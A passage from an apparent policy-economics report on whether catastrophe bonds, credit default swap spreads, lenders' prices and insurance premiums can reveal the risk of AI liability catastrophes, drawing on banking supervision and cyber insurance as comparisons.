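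The developer could get the same reduction in yield by moving the threshold 25% further from μ, so that the bond pays out in fewer disasters. It wouldn't have to make anything safer or disclose anything. According to the proposal, investors will demand a higher yield if a trigger is too narrow, but in its model they demand a lower one, because a narrow trigger protects their principal. Investors do have reason to dislike a vague trigger, which might cost them money unexpectedly.

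Under the proposed safeguard, auditors would give a weak trigger a poor rating, which would raise the yield. This works only if investors care about more than their own chance of loss. A more reliable safeguard would be to have a representative of the victims approve the trigger before the sale.

### Choosing a trigger

Reti and Weil consider triggers based on court decisions, measured events, and industry-wide losses. The best choice depends partly on whether speed or accuracy matters more.

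| Trigger | Speed | Main source of dispute | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-awarded damages | Slow, possibly years | Who was liable, and for how much | Coupon can reflect the developer's own liability |
| Measured event, such as an outage of a set length | Fast | Whether the measurement captures the harm | Developer may prevent the measured event but neglect other harm |
| Total AI losses across the industry | Faster than courts if an independent body estimates losses quickly | Which losses AI caused | Weaker, because developers share the cost of one another's failures |

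In each case, the incentive to be careful comes from the coupon, because the payout helps the developer. If the coupon is the same however carelessly the developer behaves, the developer has less reason to be careful once it has cover. Reti and Weil suggest that their index could restore some of the incentive that an industry-wide trigger would weaken.

Cyber deals already illustrate some of these choices. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, lists a Swiss Re bond based on industry losses and a $13.75 million bond from Hannover Re based on the length of outages at major US cloud providers. Bermuda plans a new licence for fully collateralised deals with measured triggers, but its regulator has yet to publish guidance on who may check the measurements, according to Walkers' *Bermuda's Proposed Parametric Special Purpose Insurer Regime* (2026).

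A bond with a measured trigger can easily miss an event that causes a large loss. In the event set from the section on disaster scenarios, the long outage accounts for only $20 million of the $51 million expected loss. A bond that pays only after an outage would not cover the faulty update, which could cost twice as much in a single event.

As one compromise, Reti and Weil propose moving the collateral into escrow as soon as a specified technical failure occurs, then releasing it once a court confirms liability. This would stop investors from withdrawing the money while the case continues. Victims would still have to wait for the court, and investors would want compensation for every year they could not use their money.

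### Market falls and losses beyond the collateral

An AI disaster could trigger the bond at the same time as AI shares fall. This is why the earlier calculation gave a market-implied probability of 3.3% when λ was 1.7%. Reti and Weil accept that this risk could deter investors, but reply that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares.

The hedge could cost more than the bond pays. Suppose an investor holds $100 million of bonds with a 12% coupon, and a disaster would halve the price of AI shares. To offset the loss of principal, the investor would have to bet against $200 million of shares. If those shares return 8% a year more than cash in ordinary years, the bet loses $16 million a year, while the coupon brings in $12 million. A smaller hedge would cost less but leave some of the risk. Hedge funds that already bet against AI shares might still find the bond attractive,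 because the coupon would help pay for those bets.

A worse problem is that the largest disasters could leave nobody able to pay compensation, or even to receive it. Collateral partly solves this because it is available even if the developer goes bankrupt. But $500 million of collateral would cover only 0.3% of a loss the size of the 11 September attacks. Investors would also demand the same coupon for a 2% chance of a $1 billion disaster as for the same chance of a $1 trillion one, if both wiped out their principal and had the same effect on their other investments.

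Reti and Weil reply that the bonds would encourage safety standards that also make extinction-level disasters less likely. This could be true of general precautions, such as better control over what agents can access. It is less likely to be true of precautions that matter only in the most extreme cases, because these hardly change the chance that a smaller disaster triggers the bond, so they would save the developer little money.

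### No AI liability bond yet

No catastrophe bond dedicated to AI liability appears to have reached the market by early December 2026. In September, Baker described AI as a future factor for these investors. Willard (2026) reports in *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures* that Luca Albertini of the fund manager Leadenhall also said investors would need suitable funds before taking on such risks. Adderley sees more sponsors combining existing risks in one deal than introducing new ones. He worked on four or five liability-related deals of another type in 2025, but only two reached the market, which he blames partly on uncertainty about extreme losses.

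Reti and Weil argue that if the bonds failed to sell, that would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy them because they distrust the trigger or already own too many AI shares. The absence of bonds is even weaker evidence of high risk, because sponsors may not have offered any. Cyber bonds disappeared for most of 2026 even though, according to Baker, investors still wanted them.

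Cyber bond investors may already bear some AI risk. If criminals used an AI model to attack Beazley's customers, the resulting claims could count towards the PoleStar trigger unless the policies or the bond excluded them. The 7% to 10.5% spreads may therefore include a charge for AI-assisted attacks, but nobody can separate it from the charge for other cyber risks.

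## Credit spreads: what lenders' prices contain

Lenders to AI companies demand a higher yearly return than on a safe loan. This extra return, called the credit spread, compensates them for the risk of default from any cause, including liability. Traders quote new spreads on large borrowers every day.

Many of these quotes are for credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that pay if a named borrower defaults. The buyer pays a yearly premium. At 100 basis points, insuring $100 of debt costs $1 a year. After a default, the seller pays the buyer the part of the debt that lenders do not recover.

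### From a spread to a default rate

If sellers wanted no reward for bearing risk, the premium would equal their expected loss:

spread ≈ default rate × share of the debt lost in a default

Traders usually assume that lenders recover 40% of their money after a default. A borrower with a 2% yearly default rate would then have a spread of 2% × 0.6, or 120 basis points.

In October 2026, the spread on CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips, rose above 1,000 basis points. CNA reported that this suggested a 63% chance of default within five years. The Poisson formula converts that figure into a yearly rate, h:

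1 − e^(−5h) = 63%, so h ≈ 20%

If lenders recover 40% of what they are owed, a 20% default rate implies a spread of about 1,190 basis points. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) puts CoreWeave's spread somewhat lower, at 1,130 in mid-October, which implies a 61% chance of default. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* cites a figure of 60% from the data company ICE.

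The implied chance of default also depends on the assumed recovery. A spread of 1,000 basis points implies a 63% chance of default if lenders recover half their money, but only 46% if they recover a fifth. Someone who knows only the spread has to guess the recovery, much as someone looking at a catastrophe bond has to guess the risk multiple.

The table applies the formula to other companies, assuming 40% recovery and using the later spread where there is one. The October figures come from CNA, except those for SpaceX and Alphabet, which come from Business Standard's *Credit swaps for tech companies reach records amid supply concerns*. The later figures come from three German market reports, *KI-Schulden* (2026), *Oracle Anleihen* and *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026).

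| | Spread in October 2026 | Later spread | Implied default rate per year | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | over 1,000 | 1,314 (25 November) | 21.9% | 67% |
| Oracle | nearly 300 | 393 (4 December) | 6.6% | 28% |
| SpaceX | 267 | – | 4.4% | 20% |
| Nvidia | about 90 | 139 (early November) | 2.3% | 11% |
| Meta | 104 | – | 1.7% | 8% |
| Alphabet | 84 | 94 (20 November) | 1.6% | 8% |
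| Index of investment-grade companies | about 60 | – | 1.0% | 5% |

The default probabilities implied by credit spreads are probably higher than the actual ones. In late November, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave CoreWeave a 28% chance of going bankrupt by 2029, according to Protos. A spread of 1,314 basis points implies about a 35% chance of default in the next two years. Part of the difference arises because a missed payment counts as a default even without a bankruptcy. The rest may be the extra return that CDS sellers want for taking on risk, or a mistake by either group of traders.

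### A hidden common factor in corporate defaults

Lenders have long faced a similar problem with λ. In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) tested whether observable conditions could explain why American corporate defaults cluster. The defaults clustered more than those conditions predicted, which meant either that one default led to others or that companies shared an unmeasured risk.

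Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009), in *Frailty Correlated Default*, estimated the size of such a shared risk, which statisticians call frailty. They used monthly data from 1979 to 2004 on 2,793 American companies outside the financial sector, of which 496 defaulted. In their model, each company's default rate is

default rate = e^(weighted observable factors + hidden common factor)

The observable factors are how far the company's assets exceed its debts relative to the assets' volatility, its recent stock return, the short-term interest rate and the stock market's return. The hidden factor is the same for every company. It moves randomly but tends to return to its average, and the effect of a shock halves in a little over three years. Defaults are independent of one another given the hidden factor's path, as in a Cox process.

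Duffie and colleagues infer the hidden factor with Bayes' rule. Their estimate of it rises when more companies default than the observable factors predict and falls when fewer do. They estimate that the hidden factor made defaults roughly three times as likely in 2001 as in 1995.

To see how much this matters to a lender, the paper forecasts how many of the 1,813 companies active in January 1998 would default over the next five years. It then repeats the forecast with the hidden factor partly or wholly separate for each company.

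| Assumption about the hidden factor | Defaults in a 1-in-20 bad outcome | Defaults in a 1-in-100 bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each company | 144 | 150 |
| Same unknown level at the start, separate changes afterwards | 180 | 204 |
| Shared throughout | 216 | 265 |

In fact, 195 companies defaulted. The chance of at least that many defaults was about 9% with a shared factor and close to zero with separate factors, although each company's chance of default was the same in all three forecasts.

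The middle row is closest to the unsure insurer's position. Uncertainty about the current level of danger raises the 1-in-100 outcome from 150 defaults to 204, even with no further shared shocks. Duffie and colleagues say that conventional methods underestimate extreme losses by an order of magnitude. The totals in the table differ by less than a factor of two, so their claim fits the probability of an extreme loss better than its size.

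Adding the hidden factor hardly improved predictions of which companies would default, so a lender who checked its forecasts one company at a time would not have noticed the problem. In a test on yearly totals, the actual number of defaults in both 1990 and 2001 was above the 99.9th percentile of the distribution predicted by the model without the factor.

Even 496 defaults were too few to estimate precisely how quickly the hidden factor returns to its average. Allowing for uncertainty about the factor's parameters raised the 1-in-100 outcome again, from 265 to 275. Duffie and colleagues estimated those parameters from data through 2004, so their 1998 forecast benefited somewhat from hindsight.

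Investors lost money through similar mistakes in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had pooled loans and sold claims on them in layers, the safest of which would lose money only if many borrowers defaulted. *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* (Luo, Tang and Wang, 2009) simulates the frailty model and attributes part of the mispricing of these claims to misspecified models and short data histories. Pricing for a high layer of AI cover has the same two weaknesses.

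### When one default changes beliefs about others

A lender can also lose money when another lender's borrower fails, because the failure can raise estimates of its own borrower's risk even if nothing at that borrower has changed. Suppose that all AI developers have the same unknown yearly rate of catastrophes that would bankrupt them, and that lenders share the unsure insurer's estimate of 1.7%. If one developer fails, lenders will triple their estimate to 5.2%. Assuming they recover 40% of what they are owed in a default, the spread on a surviving developer should rise from about 100 to 310 basis points, and the price of its five-year bonds should fall by roughly 8%.

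Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Helwege modeled this kind of contagion in *Is Credit Event Risk Priced?* (2010). Investors in the model have "fragile beliefs", meaning they are unsure both which state the economy is in and how likely each state is. They may demand a sizable premium for the risk that a default will lower prices across the bond market, even if one default seldom leads to another.

Bai, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues (2012), in *On Bounding Credit Event Risk Premia*, found that investors earn at most a few basis points for bearing the risk that a single company defaults, far less than they earn for bearing the risk of contagion. An investor with hundreds of bonds can absorb one default, but not a fall in the price of every bond at once. *Modeling Credit Contagion via the Updating of Fragile Beliefs*, a later study of European government credit default swaps, attributes most of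 the variation in spreads to contagion, especially before Europe's crisis. It attributes a significant part of the variation during the crisis to economic fundamentals.

Spreads on AI developers' debt may therefore include compensation for contagion risk as well as for expected loss. If investors became more worried about how others would react to a failure, spreads could rise without any change in λ.

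### How large the liability component could be

Suppose a catastrophe with a yearly probability of 1.7% would certainly bankrupt a developer, and its lenders would recover 40%. The addition to its spread is

1.7% × 0.6 ≈ 100 basis points

This is large enough to detect, since it is about equal to Meta's whole spread in October and slightly more than Alphabet's in November. Both companies develop frontier models. If investors recover 40% of what they are owed in a default, they are charging Alphabet for at most a 1.6% yearly chance of default from any cause, including an AI catastrophe.

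That upper limit applies to bankruptcy, though, not to λ. If only one common-cause event in ten bankrupted a developer, the liability component would be 10 basis points. In the running example, an event costs $3 billion, and a company with Anthropic's cash could pay that and still repay its lenders. The component would then be close to zero even if such events happened every few years.

Ordinary credit risk explains most of the large spreads. CoreWeave's net interest expense in the third quarter was $846 million, four times its operating income, according to Protos. Oracle's spread rose 23 basis points to its December record after a report that OpenAI, its largest cloud customer, had missed a revenue target by nearly 20%. The spread had fallen sharply in October when Oracle promised to limit how much new capital it would raise. A lawsuit against Oracle may affect its spread, but it concerns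 what the company told bondholders about its borrowing plans and its dependence on OpenAI, not harm done by AI.

The prices are also too noisy to show small effects. CoreWeave's spread fell from 1,289 to 1,155 basis points in one day in November, a bigger change than the whole liability component in the example. Oracle's spread on 25 November was 356 basis points in one data source and 376.5 in another. Trading in CDS on the ten largest cloud companies and chipmakers grew more than eightfold in 2026, to $176 billion by late October, but CNA notes that even a large company's CDS may trade fewer than ten times a day.

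Some disasters might not trigger a CDS. When UBS took over the failing bank Credit Suisse in 2023, the committee that decides such cases ruled that CDS sellers did not have to pay. If a government arranged a similar takeover of an AI developer after a catastrophe, CDS sellers might again owe nothing. Sellers who expect a rescue will charge less, however likely they think the catastrophe is.

### What lenders charge Anthropic

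Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have traded CDS. Investors instead trade CDS on the companies that supply their computing power, according to Realtid's *Wall Street köper skydd mot AI-krasch*. CDS on SpaceX, which also develops AI models, have traded since late June, when the spread was 110 basis points. That spread doesn't reflect AI risk alone, because SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites.

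Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes at the end of June, and banks later gave it a $15 billion credit line, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). The most informative prices come from a separate $35 billion deal to buy chips for Anthropic's use, in which Broadcom guarantees the senior debt while the junior lenders depend on Anthropic. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating* reports that the senior debt pays 5.75% and the junior debt 8.5%.

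The difference of 275 basis points is a rough upper limit on what these lenders charge for Anthropic's liability. If the junior lenders would recover nothing after a catastrophe, a 1.7% annual chance of catastrophe would account for 170 of the 275. But the difference also compensates lenders for every other reason Anthropic might default. Some similar junior debt was yielding over 10% by late November, after Anthropic had disclosed the size of its spending commitments.

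Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) rated the junior debt BB+ in June, one notch below investment grade. It did not have enough data for a full financial model, so it used a scoring system based on revenue, adjusted operating income and Anthropic's own forecasts. EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026) also notes that KBRA relied on selected company data. None of the scoring system's inputs measures liability for a rare catastrophe.

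The three largest credit rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had not published ratings of Anthropic by late October. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reports that bankers were pressing for investment-grade ratings for both companies. By November, fund managers expected Anthropic to get a rating in the BB range, which is below investment grade, according to *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

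Their main concern was the spending commitments. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax, told The Business Times that the rating would also depend on Anthropic's short operating history and its circular relationships with business partners. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* predicts a dispute over whether the agencies should judge AI companies by cash flow and debt or by new measures better suited to those companies. A generous rating on either basis would give little information about catastrophe risk.

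The contract for Anthropic's credit line ties the interest rate to the company's credit ratings. Anthropic would pay 0.75 percentage points over a benchmark with an A rating and 1.25 points with a BBB− rating. The banks would therefore earn more for bearing liability risk only if the rating agencies took that risk into account. If lenders recovered 40% of what they were owed in a bankruptcy, a 1.7% yearly chance of bankruptcy would justify adding about 1 percentage point to the rate, twice the difference between the A and BBB− rates.

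### How to separate liability from other credit risk

Researchers often use event studies for this sort of problem. They measure how prices change around a piece of news, then subtract the change at comparable companies that the news should not affect. Two earlier studies cited by Duffie and colleagues found that a major credit event at one firm goes with wider spreads at others. An equivalent study for AI might calculate

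liability effect ≈ change in developers' spreads − change in infrastructure companies' spreads

If developers' spreads rose by 12 basis points after an agent broke into a hospital's computers, and data-centre companies' spreads rose by 5, the estimate would be 7 basis points. The subtraction would remove the effect of news about interest rates or demand for AI that moved both groups' spreads equally.

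But infrastructure companies depend on the developers, so a lawsuit that threatened OpenAI would also threaten Oracle. Oracle's spread would rise, and the subtraction would remove part of the effect. Share prices are also a poor substitute, because shareholders profit if AI investment succeeds, whereas lenders get back only their principal and interest. *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* reports that AI companies' shares rose strongly in late November, in the same week that several of their CDS reached records.

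An event study would also detect only fairly large effects. Alphabet's spread rose by 5.1 basis points on 29 October, its largest one-day rise since July. If an incident raised lenders' estimate of λ from 1.7% to 2.0%, and an event would certainly bankrupt Alphabet, its spread should rise by 18 basis points, which would be obvious. If only one event in ten would bankrupt it, the rise would be about 2 basis points, too small to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading.

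Changes in the law might be more informative than incidents. A break-in can affect a developer's sales and regulation as well as its expected damages, but a court ruling that unexpectedly capped those damages would mostly change who pays. If developers' spreads then fell much more than other companies', liability would be the likely reason. A cap that legislators had debated for months would be less useful, because prices would have started to adjust before the vote.

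One could also compare the secured and unsecured debt of the same company. Secured lenders have first claim on particular assets, while in an American bankruptcy victims' claims generally rank equally with unsecured debt. Large damages therefore reduce what unsecured lenders recover, even if secured lenders are repaid in full. Bad news about revenue should affect both kinds of debt, but bad news about liability should widen the gap between their spreads by more. This comparison requires a developer whose secured and unsecured debt both trade regularly.

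### Harm beyond the company's value

Even a perfect measure of the liability component would leave out most of the harm from the largest disasters. Suppose a developer has $50 billion of assets, $30 billion of unsecured debt, and a 1.7% chance each year of owing damages to victims, whose claims rank equally with its debt.

| Damages owed | Share of their money lenders recover | Addition to the spread |
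|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 100% | none |
| $50 billion | 63% | 64 basis points |
| $200 billion | 22% | 133 basis points |
| $2 trillion | 2% | 166 basis points |
| $20 trillion | 0.2% | 170 basis points |

With damages of $20 billion, the developer has just enough to pay everybody. If damages are higher, lenders have to share its assets with the victims. The harm in the last row is 100 times that in the third, but the spread is only 28% higher.

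Like investors in catastrophe bonds, lenders therefore offer little reward for precautions that matter only in the largest disasters. If the developer halved the probability of the $200 billion disaster, its fair spread would fall by 67 basis points, saving it about $200 million a year in interest. If it instead limited the damage from a $20 trillion disaster to $2 trillion, the spread would fall by less than 4 basis points, saving it about $11 million a year.

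## Whether a regulator can read the risk from the price

A regulator has no better record of AI catastrophes than insurers do, so it might hope to learn λ from their prices. Market prices can combine information that no single forecaster has, because many people know a little about a company and can profit by trading on what they know. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) traces this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and cites a study suggesting that orange juice futures predict the weather better than the US National Weather Service. It also cites Gary Stern, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, who valued market data because they arrive almost continuously, come from people with money at risk, and cost supervisors almost nothing.

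Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *AI Governance through Markets*. They expect careful insurance pricing to reduce companies' incentive to play down their risks, but accept that opaque models, shared components and unsettled law make such pricing hard.

Having money at risk improves forecasts only if mistakes cost money reasonably soon. Orange juice traders find out within months whether a frost has damaged the crop. An insurer that believes λ is 0.4% when it is really 5%, however, has an 82% chance of getting through four years without a catastrophe. During those years it would probably charge less than its rivals, win customers from them and report good profits.

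### Many rates fit one premium

A premium depends on several quantities besides λ:

premium = λ × share of policies that claim × payout per claim + ordinary losses + loading

The share of policies that lead to a claim depends on how many firms an event affects and how many of them are liable for the damage. The payout is the loss or the policy limit, whichever is smaller.

| Part of the price | Can a regulator observe it? |
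|---|---|
| λ | No |
| Size of the loss | Partly, from ordinary claims and past technology failures |
| Chance of being held liable | Partly, once courts have decided enough cases |
| Policy limit | Yes, from the contract |
| Loading | Partly, because it can see the insurer's capital but not the return investors require |

Small errors in estimating the other inputs to the premium lead to large errors in estimating λ. In the running example, the insurer charges $38,700 a policy. Suppose a regulator knows the premium, the policy limit, the ordinary losses and the capital rule, but has to guess what share of policyholders would claim after an event and what the insurer pays for capital.

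| Share that would claim | Cost of capital | λ implied by a premium of $38,700 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 8% | 6.9% |
| 33% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 6% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 9% | 0.6% |

The first row uses the insurer's own figures. If the regulator overestimates the cost of capital by one percentage point, it will conclude that catastrophes are about a third as likely as the insurer believes. Even if the regulator gets the cost of capital right, it will learn only the insurer's estimate, which could be wrong.

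### Harm that nobody has to pay for

The premium also leaves out any harm above the policy limit. A $50 million policy, the largest limit that specialist AI insurers advertise, covers 0.05% of a $100 billion harm. If such a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening this year, the expected harm is $100 million but the insurer's expected payout is only $50,000. As with a catastrophe bond, the premium would be the same if the disaster caused only $1 billion of harm.

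| Source of payment | Most it would pay | Share of a $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policy | $50 million | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's reported cover in 2025 | $300 million | 0.3% |
| Reti and Weil's initial catastrophe bonds | $500 million | 0.5% |
| All 10,000 policies in the running example | $10 billion | 10% |

A similar limit applies to judgment-proof developers, who can't pay all the damages they would owe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a developer whose system had killed a million people would have no financial reason to care whether the harm was greater.

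Higher policy limits would bring more of the harm into the price. But Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that more cover also increases moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. Insurers can reduce moral hazard with deductibles and inspections. If they do this badly, higher limits would make large disasters more likely, even though the price would tell a regulator more about the risk of them.

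Shareholders in a large developer can lose much more than its insurers. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it went public, so its shareholders would bear most of a $100 billion loss. But a 0.1% yearly chance of that loss is an expected loss of only $100 million a year. Even if investors deducted 20 years of expected losses, the company's value would fall by only 0.1%. The shares opened 34% above the offer price on the first day of trading, so nobody could pick out such a small effect.

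### When acting on a price destroys its information

Even if a regulator could remove the loading and adjust for policy limits, it would have a problem using the result to decide which developers need stricter supervision, because investors would expect it to act and would set their prices accordingly.

Suppose that the regulator wants to intervene at every developer whose failure rate is above 3%, and that intervening would cut the rate to 1%. Investors know each developer's true rate and expect the regulator to succeed.

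| Developer | Rate without intervention | Rate implied by the price |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1% | 1% |
| Middling | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Dangerous | 5% | 1% |

The middling developer now looks the most dangerous, and a price that implies 1% could belong to either the safe developer or the dangerous one. If intervening at every developer with that price would cost too much, the regulator might leave them all alone. Investors would then expect the dangerous developer to remain dangerous, and its price would imply 5%. But the regulator would intervene if the price implied 5%, and investors who expected this would bring the implied rate back to 1%. No price for the dangerous developer is therefore consistent with how the regulator would respond to it.

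Bond and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, investors know a firm's true condition, while the regulator sees only the price and a rough signal of its own. If that signal is too imprecise, the model has no equilibrium. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in trading, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for some firms because they would lose money.

The regulator can avoid this problem if its own information is good enough. In the example, a developer with a rate just above 3% has the same price as one with a rate of 1%. The regulator can tell them apart if its inspections always measure the rate to within one percentage point. More generally, the largest possible error must be less than half of what intervention would achieve for a firm at the threshold. If the error is only slightly below this limit, the regulator may still misread the market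 and intervene too often if it watches share prices, or too seldom if it watches debt prices.

An AI regulator would struggle to meet this standard. After four clean years, the unsure insurer's 90% range for λ runs from almost zero to 6.6%. A regulator with no better evidence could not tell whether λ was 1% or 3%, so it would need to learn much more from its own inspections before it could safely rely on prices. Bond and colleagues treat market data as a complement to supervision, not a substitute for it.

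The problem arises only when intervention helps whoever holds the security. If the regulator usually responded by forcing a developer to withdraw its best model, intervention would probably lower the share price further. More dangerous developers would then always have lower share prices, and the regulator could rank them correctly if nothing else affected those prices. But withdrawal would help insurers and catastrophe bond investors by making a payout less likely, so insurance and bond prices would remain ambiguous.

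Bond and colleagues consider four remedies.

| Remedy | Does it work? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Watch both debt and shares | Only if the regulator's own information is fairly good | Both must trade actively |
| Publish the regulator's findings before trading | Only if those findings are fairly good | Firms may give inspectors less access |
| Trade a contract that pays $1 if the regulator intervenes | Yes, even if the regulator knows little | Everyone must be able to verify the intervention |
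| Commit in advance to a rule based only on the price | No, though it can prevent a breakdown in trading | The regulator must mistreat some firms |

The contract separates the two explanations for a low price. Suppose the price of insurance on a developer implies a 1% failure rate. If the contract trades near zero, investors think the developer is safe, but if it trades near $1, they think the developer is dangerous and expect the regulator to deal with it. Such a contract may be hard to arrange for AI, because much supervision happens through private requests that outsiders cannot verify.

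All of this assumes that investors are already well informed. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009), an early draft, raises the concern that intervention gives speculators less reason to trade on what they know. A speculator might spend $1 million investigating a developer's safeguards, hoping to profit by buying protection before others discover a flaw. If the regulator notices the price rise and has the flaw repaired, the protection loses its value, and the speculator may not investigate next time.

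### What bank supervisors learned from debt prices

Bank supervisors have more experience reading risk from prices than any AI regulator has. Many proposals for doing so have focused on subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after it has paid its depositors and most other creditors. Its holders lose money if the bank fails but gain little if a risky strategy succeeds, so they worry about much the same things as supervisors.

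Evanoff and Wall (2001), in *Sub-debt yield spreads as bank risk measures*, tested whether the yield spread on subordinated debt could predict the ratings that supervisors gave large American banking organisations after examining them. They compared each of 452 ratings from 1985 to 1999 with the spread and several capital ratios at the end of the previous quarter. Capital ratios mattered because the law already required supervisors to act when a bank's capital fell too low.

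The capital categories that triggered this action had almost no predictive power. The spread predicted better than any capital ratio, though its advantage over the best one was not statistically significant. Models that used the spread identified over half of the weak banks but also misclassified many others.

Only 13 of the 452 ratings were weak, so false alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings. For example, if a model caught seven of the 13 and wrongly flagged a fifth of the other 439, 88 of its 95 warnings would be false. Supervisors could tolerate that many false alarms if a warning led only to an extra inspection, but not if it automatically restricted the bank's business. For AI, nobody could calculate the share of false alarms, because there are no past catastrophes to compare with the prices.

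Like CDS spreads, these spreads depend on how much creditors expect to lose in a failure. They also vary with how easily the debt trades, according to other research that Evanoff and Wall cite.

Expected bailouts made the spreads even harder to read. After the government rescued all the creditors of Continental Illinois in the 1980s, investors had reason to think they would not lose money on the largest banks' debt. Studies of the early and mid-1980s found only mixed evidence that spreads reflected risk. By the end of the decade, subordinated creditors of large failed banks were taking losses, and an influential study of the following years found that spreads rose with risk, as theory predicts.

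Prices can again stop reflecting risk during a crisis. *Sub-Debt = Senior Debt?* (2009), a blog post, compares spreads in the United States and five European countries. Subordinated debt had higher spreads than senior debt in Europe, as one would expect, but the two were almost identical in the United States. Investors may have expected the government to protect both kinds of debt, and they might expect the same for a large AI developer.

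*The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (DeYoung et al., 2001) examines the opposite question of whether supervisors know things that investors do not. It found that examinations produced useful information that debt prices did not immediately reflect. According to Bond and colleagues, the debt of weaker banks rose in price after an unexpectedly poor examination. Investors apparently expected supervisors to fix the problems, as in the example of the dangerous developer.

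American officials eventually chose to watch these spreads without giving them a formal role. In a 1999 study, Federal Reserve Board staff suggested that a well-designed requirement to issue subordinated debt was feasible and would probably add significant market discipline. Congress then asked the Board and the Treasury for a joint report. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee's *Requiring Large Banks To Issue Subordinated Debt* (2001) notes that this report acknowledged evidence that voluntary issuance encouraged discipline. But the Federal Reserve Board and U.S. Treasury Department (2001) concluded that the net benefits of a requirement were not clear enough to justify one. Almost all the largest banks already issued such debt, and supervisors already used its yields to help judge their condition.

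Creditors did not prevent the build-up of risk that led to the 2008 financial crisis. *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline* (Min, 2015) reports that most people blamed outside obstacles rather than the theory of market discipline, and that policymakers went on to rely on market discipline even more.

### Did cyber insurers price the risk?

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison in some ways, because its insurers also had to price the risks of a new technology with little data. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that they priced them badly. Insurers mostly relied on questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a firm had set up its encryption. More thorough assessments might have driven customers to competitors. Most premiums therefore depended on a firm's revenue or industry, and a firm that improved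 its security often saved nothing.

Insurers also learned less from claims than one might expect, because the lawyers they hired after an attack sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards the victim had used. Such a record might help a plaintiff. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware surprised the industry, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. A regulator relying on earlier premiums would not have foreseen the surge.

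Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that crude prices can still be useful. Cyber insurers now keep total claims well below premiums, even though they cannot measure each customer's risk precisely. If premiums rise with how much AI a firm uses, the firm has a reason to use less where the risk outweighs the benefit. Trout completed the underlying research before joining AIUC.

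The two sides are partly talking about different decisions, one about how much care to take and the other about how many tasks to run. Suppose two firms each give their agents 50,000 tasks a year. The careful firm has expected losses of $5,000 and the careless one $15,000, but the insurer cannot tell them apart and charges both $10,000 before loading. If the careless firm adds safeguards, its premium stays the same, as Schwarcz and Wolff would predict. If either firm doubles its number of tasks, its premium doubles, as Trout would want. The extra charge is too high for the careful firm and too low for the careless one, but it gives both a reason to consider whether they need the extra tasks.

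A regulator can read the risk from the price only if the premium depends on how much the firm uses AI. A premium based on revenue would not change if a company replaced half its staff with AI agents and kept the same sales. The number of tasks AI performs or the amount the firm spends on models would be a better basis.

Trout's evidence from cyber insurance is also weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary losses. In a year without a common-cause event, the insurer in the running example pays out $100 million of its $387 million in premiums, or 26%. If λ were 5% instead of 1.7%, it would still pay out 26% in 19 years out of 20. A few years of good results show that an insurer has priced frequent losses well, but they are weak evidence that it has priced rare ones well.

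Trout also argues that insurers price catastrophes quite accurately when they cover them knowingly, and nuclear power is his best example. Most current AI exposure probably doesn't meet that condition, because it is in silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI risks.

### Refusals, low limits and competing quotes

If prices are hard to interpret, a regulator might look at whether insurers will sell cover at all. *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the cyber chief at the insurer Liberty called Anthropic's warning to investors a signal, but that warning is consistent with almost any value of λ.

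A refusal is more informative if it is selective. If insurers refuse all developers, they may lack capital, data or reinsurance. If they refuse one developer and keep covering its rivals on the same terms, they have probably learned something about that developer. It could be a safety problem, but it could also be a lawsuit or a refusal to answer questions. Exclusions are harder to interpret, because many insurers file standard wording that they may never use.

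A regulator learns most from shrinking limits when it can see the total cover an insurer will sell on each provider, as well as the limit on each policy. If an insurer halves that total for one provider and leaves the others unchanged, it may have raised its estimate of how often that provider will fail or how many customers a failure would affect.

Evidence from banking suggests that a regulator can learn something even when a firm doesn't issue a security. Evanoff and Wall cite a study that found financially weaker banks were less likely to issue subordinated debt, perhaps because investors would have charged them more. The comparison was possible because other banks kept issuing it. No one can yet compare AI developers this way, but if several regularly sold catastrophe bonds and one stopped, a regulator should ask why.

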